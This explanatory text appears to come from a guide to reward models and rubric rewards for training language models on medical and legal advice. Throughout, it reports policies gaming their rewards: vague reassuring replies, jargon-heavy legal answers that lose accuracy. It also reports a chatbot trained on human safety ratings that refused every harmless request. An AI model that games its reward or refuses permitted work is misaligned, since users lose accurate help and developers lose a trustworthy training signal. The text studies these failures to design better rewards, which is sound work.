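Training the classifier minimises −log p for acceptable responses and −log(1 − p) for unacceptable ones. The reward can then be either p or the score s, which equals the *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)). The two behave very differently when p is near 0 or 1. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the reward grows by only 0.009 if it is p, but by 2.3 if it is the log-odds. A policy trained on log-odds therefore keeps gaining reward by pushing p closer to 1, where the classifier has few labelled examples. Using p limits this incentive, but the rewards barely differ when p is close to 0 for every response.

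The classifier's score measures its confidence that a reviewer would call the response acceptable, not how good the response is. An adequate reply of a familiar kind might therefore score 0.99, and an excellent but unusual one 0.80.

A *preference model* learns from comparisons instead of labels. It gives every response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

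P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A and 1.31 if the annotator preferred B.

Only the difference between the two scores counts, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A score of 2 may therefore belong to the less dangerous of two dangerous answers, and a developer can't set a pass mark of 2 and expect everything above it to be safe. This isn't a problem for GRPO or RLOO, which compare responses to the same prompt.

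DeepSeek used two reward models for the general conversation part of R1's training. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order varied at random, and the company kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset, so that the model would not learn to favour long answers. A classifier can learn any feature that separates its examples, including features nobody thought about. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

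### When half the rewards go to bad answers

Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are acceptable, and a classifier passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 responses, 100 are acceptable, and 90 of them pass. Of the 900 others, 90 also pass. Half of the 180 rewarded responses are therefore unacceptable, even though the classifier judges 90% of all responses correctly. If half of the policy's responses had been acceptable, 90% of the rewarded ones would have been too. Testing a classifier on an even mix of good and bad examples can therefore make it look far more reliable than it will be on a weak policy.

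If the classifier's mistakes were random, training would still improve the policy. Acceptable responses would earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.1, so acceptable responses would become more common and the share of undeserved rewards would fall. But classifiers tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose 80 of the 90 bad responses that passed are fluent, reassuring and vague, and the classifier passes every response of this kind. These responses then earn 1.0 each, while acceptable ones average 0.9 and all others about 0.01.

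With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this formula in a similar example, where the worst of three responses starts with a probability of 2% but has the highest reward. Applied to the average reward of each kind of reply in the made-up case, it gives:

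| β | Average reward | Acceptable replies | Vague replies | Rewarded replies that deserve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.18 | 10% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 30% | 29% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 41% | 55% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 31% | 68% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 14% | 86% | 13% |

At first, acceptable and vague replies both become more common because both score far above the average. Once nearly every reply passes, the only difference left is that vague replies score 1.0 and acceptable ones score 0.9, which favours the vague replies. The classifier's 10% error rate on bad responses applied to the original policy's responses. At β = 0.05, the same classifier passes almost every bad response that the policy still produces.

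### Over-optimized reward models

In the table, the reward keeps rising while the share of acceptable replies rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized against each proxy, either by training a policy with PPO or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

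They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

Here a determines how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and b how quickly the proxy's faults begin to outweigh the gains. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning rises and falls more slowly. Meanwhile, the proxy's own score keeps rising, eventually roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

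Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the harm from over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy did barely better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimize more than smaller ones. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds, a larger β can stop a policy before quality declines, but it can't make up for a bad classifier.

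They also show that random error alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would never fall. The decline must have another cause, such as an error that grows with optimization, like the vague replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks all responses correctly, so choosing the response it scores highest does no harm.

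Later work has found the same pattern in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* found a similar rise and fall with rubric rewards on medical prompts. When DeepSeek trained R1, the helpfulness model's reward kept increasing as performance on programming contests declined, so the company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

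Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far more data can help. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality among responses, and p describes how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If there are few comparisons, letting the policy move further from the original gains nothing and risks over-optimization. More comparisons help, but only through a logarithm. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by less than 40%.

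The general form of the law fitted their experiments closely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. However, the experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of the original policy's responses, so they don't show how well the law describes training with PPO or GRPO. They also used a model in place of human judgement, as Gao and colleagues did. Still, the results suggest that buying more comparisons of medical or legal answers will bring quickly diminishing returns.

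### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

Even when annotators get careful instructions, a classifier trained on their ratings can fail to learn them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without moralising, and to answer harmless ones. They first gave detailed instructions to experienced annotators and trained a reward model on the annotators' ratings. The chatbot trained with this reward model refused every harmless request in their evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data had a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

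Their alternative puts the instructions directly into the reward, as short yes-or-no statements called *propositions*. Examples are "Response contains a short apology" and a statement that the response criticises the user. A language model checks each one, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ. The total reward is

reward from a preference model trained only for helpfulness + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

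The weights come from rankings. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the rules put a brief, polite refusal above a judgemental one, and both above compliance. The researchers had a model write four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then chose weights that would minimise a *hinge loss* on every pair:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

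The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a judgemental refusal 1.2 and a polite one 1.0, and the probabilities of "judgemental" are 0.95 and 0.05 respectively. With a weight of −1 on that proposition, the totals are 0.25 and 0.95, and the loss is 0.3. With a weight of −2, the totals are −0.7 and 0.9, and the loss is 0. The real version used 18 to 23 such features for each type of response, some of which combined several propositions, and fitting the weights took a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grading model's instructions.

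Mu and colleagues then judged the trained models' answers themselves, without knowing which model had written which. These are percentages, and F1 combines the first two columns into one score:

| Training data or reward | Avoided unsafe content | Did not refuse harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
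| Helpfulness and Rule Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The second row uses a corrected set of human ratings, because the original set taught the policy to refuse everything. The policy trained with Rule Based Rewards scored clearly higher on F1 than the one trained on these ratings because it refused far fewer harmless requests, although it produced slightly more unsafe content. Its lead of 1.3 points over the model trained only to be helpful is little more than the statistical uncertainty. A larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations gives the method stronger support. By an automatic measure, 96.0% of its responses avoided unsafe content, compared with 69.3% for the model trained only to be helpful. The method also needs a capable grading model. The largest one judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%.

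Shan and Shao treat this work as a forerunner of rubric rewards, and their general formula for a rubric reward is the same weighted sum. Rubric rewards such as those of Gunjal and colleagues kept the separate yes-or-no questions, the language model that answers them, and the direct use of its answers in training. But Gunjal and colleagues wrote criteria for each prompt instead of for a few types of response, and they set the weights by importance labels instead of fitting them to rankings.

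They also used the rubric as the whole reward. Mu and colleagues, by contrast, had a helpfulness model to score overall quality, so they could use propositions only for faults that are easy to describe. They recommend the same division for subjective tasks like essay writing, with rules for faults such as slang and human preferences for coherence.

### Scoring a reply to the tenant

The tenant who found a notice on her door shows how the methods differ for advice.

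| Source of reward | What it can score in a reply to her | What it requires | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Whether the stated deadline matches local law, whether a cited statute exists, length | Her jurisdiction, an up-to-date reference and a fact that a program can extract | Rejects "two weeks" because the reference has "14 days" |
| Binary classifier | Whether the reply refuses to help, uses heavy jargon or sounds alarming | Many labelled replies, including bad ones of every common kind | Rewards the look of replies that reviewers accepted |
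| Preference model | Which of two replies people would probably prefer overall | Many comparisons by people able to judge the advice | Rewards confidence or length in place of sound advice |
| Written criteria | Whether the reply asks where she lives and explains that a landlord's notice is not a court order | An expert who knows what matters, and a competent judge | Credits a reply for mentioning the topic, and ignores whatever the list omits |

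The classifier's mistake is especially easy to make with legal advice, because legal writing has a recognisable look. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model during training with a reward that turned out to have little connection with accuracy. On 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. A preference model trained on the choices of people without legal knowledge might well favour such answers too.

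A classifier could in principle learn that good replies ask where the tenant lives. It would need many pairs of replies that differ mainly in whether they ask this, and even then it might learn to reward any question. A written criterion states the requirement in one line and is easier to correct. When Mu and colleagues found that the grading model misinterpreted a proposition, they could rewrite the model's instructions and apply the change to all the data at once. With human ratings, they might have had to discard data and collect it again.

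Rules are still the best way to check the deadline, provided it can first be extracted from the reply. A program that searches for a number of days might find the two weeks that the landlord demanded and reject a reply that correctly states that the tenant has longer. A language model could extract the deadline that the reply presents as correct and pass it to the program, which would compare it with the law.

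## Writing a rubric for medical or legal advice

Written criteria can cover much of what matters in a reply to the tenant if someone who knows the field writes them well. Experts have helped write such criteria in three large projects. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals for *PRBench*, which covers law and finance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did similar work on Chinese law in *LEXRUBRIC*.

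| | HealthBench | PRBench | LexRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Health | Law and finance | Chinese law |
| Writers | Physicians | Lawyers and finance professionals | Legal practitioners and doctoral students who had passed the national legal examination |
| Questions | 5,000 | 1,100 | 649 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | 12,337 |
| Where the questions came from | Models, and people trying to make models fail | The experts' own work and their clients' questions | Real users' queries and exam-style questions by experts |

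All three projects give each criterion a weight between −10 and +10 and produced tests for finished models. A developer who wants a training reward can follow the same steps but can tolerate fewer errors.

### Choosing the questions

Akyürek and colleagues asked experts for questions that clients had sent them or that they or their colleagues would care about, and discouraged exam questions with no practical use. In 47% of the legal tasks, the person asking is not an expert. About 30% of all tasks are conversations with several turns. When the jurisdiction mattered, the experts also hinted at it, which makes it easier to agree on a correct answer.

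For LexRubric, Chen and colleagues started with more than 50,000 real queries. They scored each for difficulty, completeness, practical value, legal relevance and answerability, and kept 622. They rewrote confusing queries that raised a worthwhile legal problem. Legal experts also wrote 250 exam-style questions.

Filtering gives the experts questions they can answer, but it also tends to remove messages like the tenant's, which leaves out where she lives and what the notice says. A policy trained only on complete questions is unlikely to learn to ask for missing facts. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, in which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use HealthBench to test their own company's medical assistant, lists asking for missing context among the benchmark's seven themes, along with emergencies, uncertainty and fitting the explanation to the reader. HealthBench's conversations are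 partly synthetic, though, so they may lack some of the confusion in real messages. A developer with access to real queries should probably leave some of them as they are.

### From an ideal answer to a list of criteria

Each question then gets its own criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at different levels of detail and found that question-specific ones were consistently better for telling the good response in a pair from the bad one. The test was fairly easy, because a model had written the bad response to fit a randomly chosen rubric.

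The LexRubric experts wrote a reference answer before they wrote any criteria. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), practising clinicians did the same on a smaller scale, writing five difficult cases, an ideal answer to each, and 184 criteria. An expert who has just written out a full answer is less likely to forget a step. But the criteria may then describe only that answer and penalise equally good ones that take a different approach.

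Before starting on individual questions, the LexRubric experts also agreed on standards for eight recurring issues, such as emergencies, missing information, jurisdiction, legal uncertainty and the difference between writing for a lawyer and for a layperson. This helps experts working on separate questions treat the same problem the same way. HealthBench similarly has a set of 34 criteria that several physicians validated, and at least one of these criteria applies to 3,671 of its 5,000 conversations.

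Suppose the tenant's landlord has now gone to court. She writes that she has received an eviction summons that requires a written answer by a certain date, and asks what to do. She still hasn't said where she lives. Here is a made-up rubric for the reply:

| | The response… | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | says a written answer must reach the court by the stated date | +10 |
| (b) | asks for or addresses her jurisdiction | +5 |
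| (c) | names a source of free legal help | +3 |
| (d) | lists documents to gather | +2 |
| (e) | mentions settlement | +2 |
| (f) | says the summons can be ignored | −8 |

### The drafting rules

PRBench and LexRubric have nearly the same rules for wording criteria. Each criterion must of course be correct. Criterion (a) is correct here because the summons requires a written answer, but some courts only require a tenant to appear at a hearing, so a developer could not copy (a) into every eviction rubric. The other rules are these:

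- **Atomic.** A criterion tests one thing. If (c) and (d) were a single line, a reply that named a legal aid office but no documents would get nothing for it.
- **Objective.** The answer is yes or no, and most readers would give the same one. "Explains the deadline well" fails this test.
- **Self-contained.** The judge can decide from the criterion and the response, without looking anything up. If the tenant's message gives the date, (a) should contain it too. Otherwise a judge might accept a reply that gives the wrong date.
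- **No duplicates.** A line such as "warns her not to miss the deadline" would reward the advice in (a) a second time.
- **Complete.** Together, the criteria cover everything a perfect response would contain. The eviction rubric fails here, because it has no line about going to the hearing or about what happens if she misses the date.

The wording of a criterion can make its examples optional. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tell the judge in *RubricHub*, a large collection of rubrics written by models, that a response can meet a criterion containing "such as", "for example" or "including" without giving any of the listed examples. A reply that mentions cramps therefore meets a criterion about side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". The LexRubric judge has the same instruction, so "lists documents such as the lease" would not require a reply to mention the lease.

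The LexRubric instructions also contain a sample criterion about a court summons. It requires the response to tell the user to take the summons seriously and appear or respond on time, *or* consult a lawyer promptly. A lenient judge could give full credit for "talk to a lawyer soon", but a tenant who follows that advice and gets an appointment after the deadline may lose her case. This is a good reason to give the deadline its own line, as (a) does.

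Penalties such as (f) need care, because a "yes" from the judge means the response did something wrong. Li and colleagues trained one policy on rubrics with only positive criteria and another on rubrics that also had penalties. The policy trained without penalties scored 66.2 on HealthBench, and the policy trained with them scored 63.2. They attribute the gap to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding the absence of a fault, but a criterion such as "does not say the summons can be ignored" would give points to a reply that says nothing useful. For an error as serious as (f), it seems better to keep the penalty and use a judge that applies it reliably.

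### Where the rules conflict

The experts behind these projects sometimes broke their own rules, and some of the lapses show that the rules can conflict. For instance, making a rubric complete tends to produce duplicate criteria. One PRBench task concerns a man in New Hampshire whom police charged with illegal wiretapping after he filmed an officer searching his home without a warrant. Four criteria address whether the officer could expect his words to stay private. They cover public places in general, the public setting of this case, the inside of the house, and the house and driveway together. Each is a slightly different legal point, but a reply that makes the argument once for both places would probably meet all four, and a reply that misses the argument fails all four.

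The atomic rule conflicts with keeping a rubric short. One criterion in a PRBench finance rubric requires "at least 5" of seven assumptions, and another requires "all 4" steps in a list. Six of the rubric's 17 criteria set a required number like this. Writing every item as its own line would have made the rubric several times as long, and the grader must give a verdict on every extra line for every response in training.

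In its rule on atomic criteria, LexRubric specifically warns against combining the citation of a legal provision with its application. Yet in its published example, about who has the first claim on a car, one criterion requires the response both to cite Article 456 of the Chinese Civil Code and to state that a repairer's claim comes before a mortgage. The sample response stated the rule correctly but left out the article number, so it got no points for that criterion. It got 8 points for the next one, which covers almost the same rule without the citation. Whether the missing citation should matter depends on the reader, since a lawyer would want the article number but the car's owner might not.

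Objective wording makes it harder for a rubric to be complete, because some qualities of a good reply are hard to phrase as yes-or-no questions. A drafter who wants a calm reply to the worried parent could write "is reassuring but not complacent", but readers will disagree about whether a reply meets that criterion. "Contains no more than two warnings" is easy to check but doesn't measure whether the reply is calm. The vague criterion is probably more dangerous in training, because the judge's errors can grow as the policy learns what the judge accepts. But the precise one would push the policy to drop a third warning that the child needs. It may be best to leave such a quality out of the rubric and check it some other way.

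A self-contained criterion can also go out of date. If it states a filing deadline or a maximum dose, it will reward the old figure after the law or the medical guidance changes. Someone has to record which criteria contain such facts and review them regularly.

### What happens when bundled criteria are split

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much one of these lapses affects scores. They took criteria that bundle several requirements with "at least one of the following" or "all of the following", split each into separate criteria, and divided its points equally among them. The same judge then regraded the same responses, so any change in the score would come from the rubric's structure.

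A criterion worth 6 points with three parts shows what to expect:

| Original wording | What the response does | Points before | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one of" three warnings | Gives one | +6 | +2 |
| "All of" three warnings | Gives two | 0 | +4 |
| Penalty for "at least one of" three faults | Commits one | −6 | −2 |

Splitting should therefore lower scores when a rubric rewards "at least one of" and raise them when it rewards "all of". If the judge had simply become stricter or more lenient the second time, scores under both kinds of rubric would move in the same direction.

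The main test used HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained them. The 15.9-point drop came when GPT-5.4 regraded responses for which a weaker judge had shown a drop of 8.4 points. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. The changes were much smaller over the whole benchmark, because many conversations have no bundled criteria and the two effects partly cancel. With every bundle split, the scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the judge, and their ranking stayed the same.

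On MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations, splitting every bundle had the opposite effect and mostly raised scores. The likely reason is that penalties make up 53% of its "at least one of" bundles, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional, and splitting a penalty makes it milder for a response that commits only one of the faults (third row of the table). The increases were at most 1.8 points, and only three of the eight combinations of model and judge showed an increase clearly larger than chance. On LiveMedBench, 45% of these bundles are penalties, and splitting them lowered scores by about half a point or less. Three benchmarks are too few to confirm this explanation, but in all of them the direction of the effect follows the share of penalties.

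Dixit and Hosseini recommend that rubric writers split bundled requirements into separate criteria. The stable ranking suggests that bundles do little harm when comparing models. They matter more in training, which compares responses to the same question, so a single bundle can determine which response the update favours. If a criterion asks for at least one of three warning signs, a reply that names one scores the same as a reply that names all three, so the policy isn't rewarded for adding the other two. If it asks for all three, a policy that usually names one gets no reward for naming a second. Giving each sign its own criterion solves both problems, because each sign named then adds to the score.

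Still, splitting every bundle would be a mistake. Criterion (b) gives credit to a reply that either asks for the tenant's jurisdiction or addresses it. If (b) were split into two criteria worth 2.5 points each, a reply that correctly asks where she lives would earn only half the points. The wording "at least one of" suits cases where any one of the options is enough. As Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge, clinicians would need to judge whether that is true of a particular bundle, and they did not consult any for their experiment.

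### Setting the weights

The PRBench experts first chose one of six levels for each criterion and then a number within that level's range. Deciding how serious something is before choosing a number should make the weights more consistent. The eviction rubric fits the scale as follows:

| Level | Weights | Meaning | Eviction rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The response is inadequate without it | (a) |
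| Important | +4 to +7 | Makes the response clearly better, but it could do without | (b) |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Useful extra | (c), (d), (e) |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Minor fault or digression | |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Serious error in a response that is still broadly valid | |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical | (f) |

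These choices are debatable. A legal aid lawyer might give (c) +8, reasoning that a tenant who finds free help will learn everything else from the person who helps her.

Experts also tend to rate most of their own criteria as essential. Ismail and colleagues used weights from 1 to 5 and gave 108 of their 184 criteria (59%) the top weight. More than half of the criteria in the New Hampshire rubric are critically important on PRBench's scale. When so many criteria have nearly the same weight, the number of criteria on a topic largely determines how much that topic counts. The four criteria about the officer's privacy then count far more than a single criterion on an equally important point. One remedy is to check the total weight for each topic as well as the weight of each criterion.

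A positive and a negative criterion can also count the same thing twice. Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce a HealthBench example about a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. A response gains 10 points if it tells the user to call for help within the first two sentences, and loses 10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency care. The assistant's response didn't tell the user to call for help or seek emergency care, and this one omission made a difference of 20 points, twice the maximum weight of a single criterion. The physicians may have wanted this for an emergency, but a drafter should write such a pair only on purpose.

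### Independent review and a trial run

In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automatic check looked for criteria that broke the drafting rules. Akyürek and colleagues then asked experts who had not written the tasks to mark each criterion as valid or not. These experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Each task has about 18 criteria, so they disputed roughly one per task on average.

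That is a good result, but it only covers the criteria already in the rubric, and it is easier to agree with a reasonable criterion than to come up with it independently. Evidence on what rubrics leave out is less encouraging. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for defects in HealthBench Professional, and by majority vote, 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt called for. The models often disagreed about which criteria and conversations had defects, so the exact figure means little, but a reviewer should look for gaps as well as errors. Ismail and colleagues have their second clinician do this and check the weights.

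For LexRubric, several experts independently drafted criteria for each question and then merged them. This finds more gaps than reviewing a finished list, because each expert may think of something the others forgot. It also costs more. Each question took three rounds, each with a different expert, at $44 to $74 per expert, and the 872 questions cost about $154,000 in total.

LexRubric then tested its rubrics on responses from three Qwen3 models of very different sizes. It flagged a question if a smaller model outscored a larger one, or if good and bad responses got similar scores. An AI system looked for the defect in the rubric and suggested a repair, which legal experts had to approve. LexRubric dropped the questions that still didn't separate the models well, leaving 649 of the 872.

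The trial can reveal criteria that every response meets or that none can meet. Its weakness is the assumption that the larger model gives the better answer. On the tenant's question, a small model that wrote four sentences and referred her to legal aid might deserve a higher score than a large one that explained housing law for two pages. The experts' approval offers some protection against changing a rubric that was already right.

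A rubric intended as a training reward should be tested on responses from the policy itself. Sixteen answers from one model differ much less than answers from three models of different sizes, so a rubric that separates the models may give all sixteen the same score, which gives the policy no training signal. A practitioner should also read the highest-scoring responses. If one of them is bad advice, the rubric has a gap or an error, and training would probably make the problem worse.

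### Criteria written by models

LexRubric cost about $177 per question. At that price, rubrics would cost $3.5 million for the 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used, and over $19 million for the roughly 110,000 prompts in RubricHub. This cost is the main reason developers have models write the criteria.

Li and colleagues found that a model given only the question tends to write criteria that are generic or unrelated to what real answers contain, so they also give it a reference answer and a list of drafting principles much like those of PRBench. Several models each write a rubric for the same question, and another step merges the rubrics. Finally, a model compares two very good responses and adds stricter criteria that distinguish them. The final rubrics for medical questions average more than 30 criteria.

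This process also involves a conflict between completeness and duplication. When the model merges rubrics, it is told to combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. A general criterion and a more specific version of it therefore both stay, and a response that meets the specific one earns points for both. In one published example, a patient asks why his foot turns red after ankle surgery. One criterion gives 10 points for explaining that changes in circulation and gravity are the likely cause, and another gives 8 for describing how gravity makes blood pool in the foot.

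The evidence for these rubrics comes from the policies trained on them. Li and colleagues generated new rubrics for the medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*, whose original rubrics a model had also written. A policy trained with the original rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and one trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so this is indirect evidence that the generated criteria reward things physicians value. It doesn't show that the criteria are correct, or that physicians would prefer the resulting answers.

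The elaborate process also adds only 5.3 points on HealthBench over a simpler one. Training with criteria that a single model wrote in one step raised the policy's score from 22.8 to 60.9, compared with 66.2 for the full process. Much of the increase to 60.9 may have come from learning to answer questions, because training started from a base model with no conversational training.

Having a model derive criteria from a reference answer is risky because the model is instructed to treat the reference as authoritative. If the reference gives a wrong dose, the rubric may require that dose, and every response that gives the right one would then lose points.

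### Criteria derived from guidelines

An official guideline is a safer basis for a rubric than a model's answer. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test from an American lung cancer guideline and the evidence around it. An AI agent breaks each question into patient type, treatment, alternative and outcome, and searches the guideline material for each. It then writes an answer and extracts criteria with citations, so a clinician can check the source of each one. The test has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, with about 12 criteria per question for desirable content and 7 for errors. Each positive criterion is a must-have, should-have or nice-to-have. The errors range from near misses to catastrophic mistakes, and a single catastrophic mistake fails the whole response.

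Chen and colleagues report 90% agreement between their automatically written questions and clinicians' judgement. This is more direct evidence for the questions than for the criteria. It can't be compared with PRBench's 93.9%, which is for criteria that experts wrote and edited.

Guidelines help most where the answer is already settled. Of the 92 GAPS questions, 39 are factual, and only 7 require judgement where the evidence is thin or conflicting. Chen and colleagues left out cases that the guideline material did not support at all, though these are often the cases where a patient most needs a doctor's judgement.

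None of these projects trained the same policy on expert, generated and guideline-based criteria for the same questions and then asked practitioners which answers they preferred. Without such a comparison, it is sensible to use each source for what it does well. For the eviction rubric, the court's rules can supply (a), including what counts as a valid answer and how to file it. A model could draft (d) and suggest lines that the lawyer forgot, such as one about going to the hearing. The lawyer should decide the weights and check every line that states the law, because mistakes there would harm the tenant most.

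## Combining the criteria into one reward

A judge that checks a reply against each line of a rubric produces a list of verdicts, which the developer must combine into a single number for RLOO or GRPO. *Focal Reward* (2026) treats this step as a separate problem from writing the rubric and choosing the judge. The way the developer combines the verdicts can change which of two replies scores higher, even when the verdicts themselves stay the same.

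### Adding up the verdicts

In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and a program adds up the weights. Let sᵢ be 1 if criterion i is true of the response and 0 if it isn't, and let wᵢ be its weight. When every weight is positive, Gunjal and colleagues use

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric with penalties needs a slightly different formula. One option keeps the negative weights in the sum, divides only by the positive weights, and raises any negative result to zero:

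reward = max(0, Σ wᵢsᵢ / sum of positive weights)

The other option gives credit for every fault that the response avoids:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of penalties avoided) / Σ |wᵢ|

The eviction rubric gives 10 points for (a) the deadline for a written answer, 5 for (b) jurisdiction, 3 for (c) free legal help, and 2 each for (d) documents and (e) settlement. It subtracts 8 points for (f) telling the tenant she can ignore the summons. Suppose response A meets only (a), while response B meets (b) to (e) but not (a). Neither tells the tenant she can ignore the summons.

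| Formula | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by positive weight | 10/22 = 0.45 | 12/22 = 0.55 |
| Credit avoided faults | 18/30 = 0.60 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

Both formulas favour B, although a tenant who follows B may collect her documents carefully and still lose because her answer was late.

Unless the sum is negative, the reward with credit for avoided faults is (22 × the other reward + 8) / 30, so both rewards rank responses in the same order. GRPO's normalisation cancels both the 8 and the change of scale, so its advantages are identical under the two formulas, while RLOO's are about a quarter smaller with the credit. The 8 points that an empty reply earns for avoiding (f) therefore give it no advantage, because every other reply that avoids (f) gets them too.

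The difference appears when the sum is negative. A reply that names a legal aid office but says the summons can be ignored has 3 − 8 = −5 points. The formula raises this to zero, the same reward as an empty reply gets. If replies instead earn credit for avoiding faults, the dangerous reply gets 0.10 and the empty one 0.27. A developer who keeps the penalties should therefore not floor the reward at zero, since GRPO and RLOO work just as well with negative rewards.

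Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 for each criterion instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can count unequally under such a judge, even if it always scores a met criterion above an unmet one. Suppose stating the deadline raises the judge's score on (a) only from 0.4 to 0.6, while naming a legal aid office raises its score on (c) from 0.1 to 0.9. The deadline, with a weight of 10, adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, and the legal aid office, with a weight of 3, adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this distortion but produce more ties.

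### Asking for one overall score

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, and gives a single rating:

reward = f(prompt, response, all criteria)

Here f is the judge itself. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, it gives a whole number from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge's input labels each criterion as essential or optional, but nobody specifies how many optional criteria make up for an essential one. The judge might score response A higher because the deadline matters most, or B higher because of how much it covers. The developer can't calculate the result in advance or look up which criterion lowered a score.

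Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained policies with both kinds of aggregation on their medical questions, half of which concern diagnosis, and their science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. A third variant used the same four general criteria for every question, such as being concise and correct, and performed worse than the question-specific rubrics. Two baselines used no rubrics. In one, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and in the other, it did so after comparing the response with the reference answer.

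The relative gains mentioned earlier, up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, are for implicit aggregation compared with the simple rating. The gains were small compared with the rating that used a reference answer. Part of the 31% may therefore come from the reference answers, which the models that wrote the rubrics had seen.

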